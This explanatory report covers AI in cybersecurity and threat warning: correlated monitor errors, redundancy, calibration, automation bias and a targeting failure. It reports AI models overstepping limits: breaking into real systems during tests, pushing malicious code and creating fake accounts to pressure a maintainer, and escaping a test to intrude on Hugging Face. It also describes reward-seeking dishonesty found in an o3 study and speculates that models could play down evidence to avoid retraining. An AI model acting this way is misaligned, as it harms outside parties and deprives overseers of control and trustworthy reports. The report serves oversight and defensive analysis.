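Upgrading a neglected server can be hard even after someone finds it. A newer version of PHP may break an accounting program written ten years ago, and a small town may no longer employ anyone who understands that program. The town can pay for a replacement, disconnect the server or put a filter in front of it, but all three require money or staff. More vulnerability reports will not help with any of them, although AI might help a small team rewrite the old program or find its forgotten servers.

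Large numbers of patches also make it harder to decide which to install first. At the 2026 rate, the catalogue gains more than 300 vulnerabilities a day, and attackers will eventually use four or five of them. KIberblick advises organisations to patch according to actual risk instead of the severity score alone. Large companies can buy data on which flaws attackers are using, while small ones depend more on their suppliers to install updates automatically. This is convenient but leaves them exposed if a supplier makes a mistake.

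### Security tests that attacked real systems

In 2026, tests of AI's ability to attack computers caused some real attacks. Developers and governments run such tests partly to help defenders prepare. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during these tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

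In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that its models' behaviour was misaligned, meaning it was not what the developer intended. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Humans made the configuration mistake, but a careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company would have stopped and asked.

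A fifth incident was more troubling. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment in October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

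The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. Its October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Recognising harm when asked is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that look less like a test.

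These incidents show that a tester cannot rely on a model to notice that a target is real. They do not show that vulnerability searches are too dangerous to run, since a search can take place on an isolated copy of the code. Engineers need to cut off the outside network by means that the model cannot change, and someone other than the test's designers should check the isolation before the test starts. Both investigations came from organisations involved in the events, since Anthropic had built the models and the institute had run the test that went wrong.

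### Measuring repair as well as discovery

Anthropic's ledger could help researchers measure how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, which is the most useful number still missing. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the finding's details, and reveals the details later. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the details match. Researchers could check whether each vulnerability that attackers exploit was already in the ledger. If many were, and attackers used them before a patch existed, attackers are finding the same flaws and defenders should report and repair them faster. If attacks nearly always follow the patch, installing patches faster would do more good than searching for more flaws.

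The catalogue of vulnerabilities could also record whether someone used AI to find each one. Researchers could then test Garrity's suspicion that AI-found flaws matter less to attackers. They would need about 3,300 flaws of each kind, followed for the same length of time, to reliably distinguish an exploitation rate of 0.7% from one of 1.4%. With more than 100,000 new entries a year, they could collect enough within months.

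The 1Password researchers have released their framework for testing AI-written patches, so others can repeat the experiment with current models and more ordinary flaws. Maintainers could also count how many AI-written patches they have to correct within, say, six months.

Installation is the easiest step to measure, and Anthropic's dashboard omits it. Many web servers reveal which version of PHP they run, and Jardim expected attackers to use this information to build their lists of targets. Researchers can use it to count how many servers moved to a repaired version within a day, a month and a year of 21 October 2026. If in October 2027 roughly half still run versions that receive no patches, the next flaw that AI finds in PHP will put those servers at risk again.

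## Failures that several monitors share

Adding a second monitor is a common way to guard against a faulty one, but it works only if the two rarely fail together. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, such as the only cable into a command centre. Engineers can often remove this weakness by adding a backup, but the backup may fail for the same reason as the original. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or misleads several safeguards at once.

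*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how aviation learned from accidents that backups can fail together. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 a guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too big for it to handle. An identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up.

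### How a small overlap spoils agreement

Suppose again that one case in 10,000 is real, and that a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. About 1% of its alarms are real. Now suppose that two such detectors must both flag a case before anyone acts, and that their errors are independent. Together they flag 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of real cases and 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmless ones. Out of a million cases:

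- Real alarms: 100 × 0.9801 ≈ 98
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 98 / (98 + 100) ≈ 50%

Suppose instead that a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as an error in a database that both use. This cause makes both detectors flag the same 0.1% of harmless cases. Each also flags another 0.9% for reasons of its own, and these coincide about 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%, of the time. The total is 0.1081%:

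- Real alarms: still about 98
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001081 ≈ 1,081
- Share of alarms that are real: 98 / (98 + 1,081) ≈ 8%

Adding a third detector and requiring all three to agree would raise the share of joint alarms that are real to about 99% if the detectors' errors were independent. If the third detector shared the same cause of error, the share would rise only from 8% to 9%. When a shared cause produces most of the joint false alarms, removing it helps far more than adding detectors.

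### What AI monitors can have in common

AI monitors that look separate may share any of these:

- **One base model.** Several companies can build products on the same general model, and a blind spot in it may then appear in all of them.
- **One supplier.** A supplier's faulty update, policy change or bankruptcy can affect every monitor that depends on it.
- **Common training data.** Competing developers train on much of the same public text, and biology tools draw on the same public collections of genomes.
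- **One cloud.** Two monitors that run in the same data centre can stop at the same moment.
- **One poisoned data source.** Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in the data a model learns from. If someone got a dangerous sequence labelled as a harmless contaminant in a shared database, software trained on it in many laboratories might learn to discard that sequence.

Shared data can also get worse without an attack. The security company Radware notes that the US standards agency, NIST, no longer tries to add details such as severity to every entry in the vulnerability catalogue. In April 2026, NIST marked about 29,000 backlogged entries as not scheduled for this work. Defenders who relied on those details now have to use other sources, which vary in quality.

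Monitors can also fail together because the same people worked on them. Downer describes an airliner where the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks. Similarly, a team that writes instructions for three different models may make the same mistake in all three.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public sets of multiple-choice results and ran an experiment of their own. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In the other set, with 349 models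 and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated in the experiment, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The fact that two monitors come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

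Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. For *n* models with an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

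*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

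Mathematics problems have clearer answers, but models still fail together on them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% range 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. An agency that compares its monitors two at a time may therefore underestimate how often they all fail at once. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

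#### Why correlation matters more when errors are rare

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept it is:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))

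Two monitors can miss the same problem by coincidence, and shared causes can make this happen more often. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one method of reading models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers conclude that a model's accuracy matters more than its family.

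That conclusion may not hold for a warning system with a low false-alarm rate. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the formula gives a joint error rate of 4% from coincidence and 4.8% from shared causes. If each is wrong only 1% of the time, those rates fall to 0.01% and about 0.3%, so nearly all the joint errors come from shared causes. The worked example above, in which two detectors share a tenth of their false alarms, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. If the correlation were 0.26, about 3.5% of the joint alarms would be real.

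These correlations come from general questions on which models make many mistakes, so they may not apply to missile tracks or virus sequences. But they are a good reason to demand measurements before treating two models' agreement as confirmation.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that does not require knowing the right answers. It gives each model two opposite statements separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it does not prove the models are independent.

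### Security software that disabled its own customers

On 19 July 2024, security software from the American company CrowdStrike crashed the computers it was supposed to protect. The software watches computers for signs of attack, and that day CrowdStrike updated a feature meant to detect new attack techniques, according to The Hacker News (2024). The software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The software then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. SecurityWeek reports that the program that checked updates before release had used a different set of inputs, and that a test that might have caught the mismatch was missing.

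Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but it was enough to halt airline services and disrupt hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget. The number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

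The cause was an ordinary programming mistake, and AI monitors can fail in the same way. A second security program on the same computers would have stopped when Windows crashed, however different its methods, but a sensor on separate hardware would have kept working.

Sending each update to a small group of machines first would limit the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would wait longer for protection against a new attack. Customers who use an AI model over the internet may not be able to update in stages, because the supplier can change the model for everyone at once.

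### When the supplier says no

A monitor can also fail in an emergency because its supplier's safeguards block the work. This happened to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent carried out the entire intrusion. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads, and the intruder then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems. Radware reports that the intruder turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. An organisation that accepts data from strangers has to guard against this kind of attack as well as data poisoning in the usual sense, where the data teaches a model something false.

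Hugging Face had used language models to sort its security alerts, and they helped to detect the attack. To find out what the intruder had done, its staff then tried to give the attack records to leading models hosted by outside suppliers. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the records, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours, where Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. It also didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

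It is unclear whether a second outside supplier would have helped. Hugging Face refers to "providers" in the plural, Fortune (2026) describes an unnamed model from one American company, and Radware names Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Another company's model might have accepted the records or refused them for the same reason.

Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards. This is reasonable, because a supplier that accepted such records from anyone could also help attackers. A better remedy is to verify defenders in advance. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no frontier supplier offered incident responders a verified way to do this work, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Suppliers such as OpenAI also reserve the right to revoke verified access. A health agency could negotiate a notice period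 and telephone support at night, but a contract will not help if the supplier's systems are down.

Hugging Face and Kelley both recommend having a vetted model ready to run on one's own machines. An agency that does this has a backup that nobody outside it can switch off, though the backup may be less capable than the best hosted model. The agency also needs suitable hardware, people who can operate it, and regular tests of a model it may rarely use.

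### Sagan's warning about backups

Backups can create dangers as well as fail to prevent them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might make them less secure. He gave three reasons:

- Additional safeguards can bring hidden common faults, and each new guard might secretly be working with the attackers.
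- People may make less effort when they think someone else will catch a problem. Sagan called this social shirking.
- People who feel safer may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

The designer Don Norman gives an example of shirking in *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He adds that dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. For example, an analyst who needs three models to agree before closing each alert may soon find a way to use only one.

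Backups in nuclear warning systems have sometimes failed and sometimes been dangerous. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes two cases, drawing on Sagan's earlier research. In November 1961 the headquarters of American nuclear bombers lost contact with NORAD and with three radar stations. The lines were supposedly independent, so losing them all at once seemed to mean either an attack or an extraordinary coincidence, and bomber crews started their engines. In fact all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

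In January 1968 a bomber that served as a backup radio link for the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. Its nuclear weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion. If one had, the station's direct radio and the backup link would both have gone dead, while a separate alarm reported a nuclear blast. The accident would have looked like a successful attack to commanders in the United States.

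Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced an expected signal when they unfolded, but the software took it as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines too early. A second copy of the software would have done the same. Leveson therefore prefers simple designs to extra layers of technology, and would keep AI out of the critical functions of nuclear systems because engineers cannot adequately assure that it is safe.

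How far Sagan's argument applies depends on how much each additional guard weakens the others. In one of his calculations, each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never collapses. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn adds that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a traitor less dangerous. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

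Sagan's argument therefore supports testing backups rather than going without them. Although software does not shirk, the people who use it can. For example, an analyst who knows that two models have already cleared a case has less reason to read it carefully.

### What the remedies cost

The most effective remedy for shared errors is to use different sensors and methods, which engineers call functional diversity. An aircraft might measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation. Missile warning uses dual phenomenology, which means detecting an attack with sensors that rely on different physical signals. A health agency could compare sewage sequencing with reports from hospitals, since an error in a genome database would not change the number of patients that hospitals report. Downer warns that different methods are not fully independent, because extreme conditions can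 affect several at once.

An agency that runs a second monitor pays for more equipment and specialists, and may have to wait for the slower method. Staff also have to decide which result to believe when the two monitors disagree. In 1989 the crew of a British airliner responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other, and the plane crashed. The procedure for choosing between two monitors can be a single point of failure, so staff should agree on it before an emergency.

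Using models from separate suppliers protects well against a supplier's failure, but much less against wrong answers. If one company has an outage or withdraws access, the other's model can take over, provided it does not run in the same cloud. But the studies of correlated errors suggest that the second model will often make the same mistakes as the first. The agency also has to vet two models, pay two suppliers and perhaps trust both with secret data. It could instead keep the second model as a tested standby and spend the savings on a different kind of sensor.

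A manual fallback protects against all the AI models failing at once, but it cannot match their output. If the models that review SecureBio's flagged sequences stopped working, its staff could review only about a fifth as many flags as they can now. They would need a rule for choosing which to review, such as starting with sequences from the most dangerous virus families. Written instructions are not enough, because people lose skills they do not practise. The agency has to pay for regular practice, even though it seems wasteful while the AI is working.

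Tests with the AI switched off show whether the fallback works. Bunn notes that mock attacks on American nuclear plants have been valuable in finding weaknesses, even though the guards know when a test is happening. That knowledge makes people more alert, so a few tests should be unannounced. A warning centre that works three shifts a day could run one shift a month without AI, which is about 1% of its shifts. Someone who does not manage the centre should add known test cases, then count how many the staff find and measure how long they take.

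Turning the AI off for a test could let a real threat through. To avoid this, a second crew could keep using the AI on the same data and interrupt if they found something urgent, though the centre would have to pay that crew for the shift. The centre would also need to test a sudden failure during a busy shift, because a planned shutdown gives people time to prepare.

### What AI adds if the old system stays

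The financial case for AI is weaker if an agency has to keep its old system. An agency that keeps every reviewer whom the AI could replace saves no wages and also has to pay for the AI. Laying them off would save money but might leave it without a usable fallback. It could instead give the spare reviewers other work that keeps up their skills, such as checking a sample of the cases that the AI has dismissed.

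The AI can still be worth using if it finds events that the old system misses. Suppose each system detects 80% of real events, and staff investigate whenever either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both systems miss 4% of events (20% × 20%), so together they detect 96%. If half of each system's misses come from a shared cause, together they detect about 89%, so the AI adds 9 percentage points instead of 16.

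Investigating every alarm from either system also means more false alarms, nearly twice as many if each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is acceptable when the next step is a laboratory test, but not when it is a military response. Requiring both systems to agree would reduce false alarms, but if their misses were independent, it would also cut the detection rate from 80% to 64%. For a warning of nuclear attack, it may therefore be safer to keep the old confirmation rule and use the AI only to point people to possible threats and faults.

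Before buying an AI monitor, an agency can estimate what it would add by running it and the old system on the same past cases and counting the real events that only the AI detected. The agency can't work out this count from the two overall scores. If the old system detected 80 out of 100 events and the AI detected 90, the AI might have found anywhere from 10 to all 20 of the events that the old system missed.

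## When should people believe an AI's threat assessment?

Testing a monitor on past cases shows how many events it finds, but an officer on duty has to decide whether to believe a particular assessment. That depends on whether such assessments are usually right, whether the stated confidence matches how often they are right, and whether people use the advice well. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 99.9% confidence is accurate and badly overconfident. Even a model with reliable confidence figures does no good if officers ignore it.

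### What a confidence figure is worth

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Suppose a model marks 200 security alerts as 90% likely to be real attacks. If investigators find that about 180 were real, the model is well calibrated at that level. If they find that only 120 were real, staff can still use the figure by reading 90% as 60%, as long as the error stays the same.

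A well-calibrated model can still be useless for choosing which alerts to investigate. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 alerts are real. A model that gives every alert a 1% chance of being real is perfectly calibrated, but it gives investigators no reason to check one alert before another. A model that gives 20 alerts a 50% chance and the rest 0% is just as well calibrated if 10 of those 20 are real, and investigators can skip the other 980.

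A model's highest confidence levels matter most and are the hardest to check. Even if a model assigns 99% confidence to 20 judgments and all are correct, this doesn't establish that the 99% figure is accurate, because a model that was right only 90% of the time would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

A model can also lose its calibration when it moves from testing to service. Suppose engineers test it on data in which one case in ten is an attack, and it learns to give a certain pattern a 90% chance of being an attack. If only one case in 10,000 is an attack in service, the same pattern has about a 0.8% chance by Bayes' rule. The Pentagon wants a confidence score on every alert from its new software, but officers can rely on the scores only if someone checks them under the conditions where the software will be used.

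### Why rare events defeat testing

Consider a warning system that makes one assessment a minute, or about 5.3 million in ten years. Its owners want to show that it would raise less than one false alarm a decade, so its error rate *p* must be below about 1 in 5.3 million. The chance of getting through *N* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, they need enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

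*N* ≈ 3 / *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the estimate for the Space Force's filter also used it. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Here the rule requires about 15.8 million trials with no error, or 30 years of operation at one assessment a minute. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 25 million trials.

Engineers could collect 15.8 million readings much faster by recording many sensors at once, but the rule assumes the trials are independent and represent the conditions the system will meet. Readings from one summer would share the same angles of sunlight and the same few types of missile. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from sunlight on high clouds, a condition that might easily be absent from a few months of data. Simulated trials are even easier to produce, but they test the system only on situations the engineers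 imagined.

The owners can avoid most of this testing by allowing the software more false alarms and filtering them with a separate check. Suppose the software raises up to one false alarm a day, and the check lets through only one in 3,650 of them. About one false alarm a decade would then get through. Showing that the software meets its target would take about 4,300 error-free trials, and showing the same for the check would take about 11,000. But this works only if the software and the check fail for different reasons, so engineers would have to test the check on the kinds of signal that fool the software.

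### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tournaments offer the best public evidence of how well AI judges uncertain events, because they score stated probabilities against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

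Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament. The spring comparison used just 99 questions. The professionals scored better on 64% of them, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

In another contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

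The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a third comparison. But *The copier line*, a critical analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster can therefore do well by staying close to a price that already combines many people's judgements, but a warning officer has no such price for the chance that a missile is real.

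These results show that AI can weigh ordinary evidence about as well as skilled people, but threat assessment differs from the tournaments in several ways. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Forecasters could look up earlier figures and news, and they had far more time to think than a missile's flight would allow. They also didn't face an attacker trying to mislead them.

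The habits that win forecasting tournaments also work badly for unprecedented events. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most questions, but it makes a bot less likely to predict a surprise attack. Tournament scores may not reveal the problem for years. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each month, a bot that always gives it a 0% chance is more likely than not to have a perfect record after five years.

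### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject a machine's advice when the evidence supports it. It can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

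*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with a moderate background in AI, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answers most often after AI advice. They switched an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it does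 not show that a short course would make someone overconfident.

For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 18.2% for the survey group (95% range 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

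The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

The public and the cadets had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, the public did not switch to the AI's correct answer in 45.1%, and the cadets did not in 44.4%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that they include cases in which someone already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

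That problem does not explain the cadets' lower automation bias. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so wrong advice should have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled. But they changed their answers less often in general, which may account for some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training was the cause. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

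Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in a real warning centre. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while operators often see the machine's output first. The experiments also could not measure what happens when a machine gives no warning and people fail to notice a threat. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a monitor can therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

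### The school in Minab

The strike on the elementary school in Minab happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated but differ on how much AI contributed.

The American military had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, and the satellite images were seven years old. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on American newspapers, reports that several reviews of the site also failed to correct the database.

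The military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to strike each target. The system included Anthropic's Claude and, according to The Decoder, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

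Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. A French summary of the report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and overuse of Maven. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from outdated information. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

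These accounts are largely compatible. Software can process a database correctly and still recommend a school as a target because the database lists it as a naval building. A person can then approve the target because both the software and the database entry support it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is still unclear what that person had been able to check.

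Confidence should fall as information gets older. If 2% of the buildings in a database change their use each year, about 13% will have changed after seven years. A program that matched a building to its seven-year-old entry with 99% confidence would be about 86% likely to be right about the building's current use. Across 1,000 such targets, roughly 140 assessments would be wrong, even though the program reported 99% confidence in each.

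US Central Command, which ran the American operations, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). More AI could help if it draws on different information. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. Software that compared old and recent images might have flagged these changes.

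### Assessments that please the evaluator

A general model might also skew an assessment toward what its evaluators want. Developers train these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended, and its behaviour would look the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

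To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

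Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded late in training than it did early on.

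This is indirect evidence about threat assessment. The experiments covered coding tasks, o3 is now an old model, and the public version had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a model in use as a kind of grader, and an agency's staff could play a similar role. If analysts rate reports that confirm their views as more useful, and the developer trains the next version of the model on those ratings, the model could learn to confirm what the analysts already think. Soviet officials did something similar when they fed VRYAN, their program for estimating the risk of an American attack, data that matched their fears.

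An agency could look for this by giving a model the same evidence several times and changing only the description of what the commander expects. If the model's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 30% to 60% when it is told the commander is worried, it is responding to something other than the evidence. A model that passes may still have the problem. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a comparison as a test and answer accordingly, which is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training. An agency would probably need the developer's help to do the same.

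A classifier that sorts missile tracks cannot tailor its output to what a commander wants to hear, because it has no information about that. People can still bias it through the training examples they choose.

### When the threat is another AI

Independent evidence is most needed when the threat is itself an AI. This has already happened at Hugging Face, where staff used a language model to investigate an intruder that turned out to be escaped OpenAI models. If an agency asks a model whether another copy of the same model has broken out of a test, it is relying on a judge that probably shares the other copy's blind spots, as the research on correlated errors suggests. If the agency asks the developer instead, the company will be judging its own product and will have a commercial interest in the answer.

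The model might also have its own reason to mislead. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. A model of the second kind might play down evidence that would lead its developer to retrain it. A model could instead exaggerate risks if training has rewarded it for raising concerns about AI. Nobody has shown that either happens in real threat assessments, but an agency could not rule this out by asking the model.

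A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it replayed its incident with Claude Mythos 5. Investigators should rely on records that the suspected model cannot alter, such as network logs kept on separate machines. They can still use AI to search those records if people can confirm what it finds. For example, anyone with access to the logs can check a claim that an account copied 40 files at 3 a.m., even if they don't trust the model that made the claim.

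### Making assessments easier to check

American intelligence agencies already have rules for judgements that their readers cannot easily verify. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An agency could hold an AI's assessments to the same standards.

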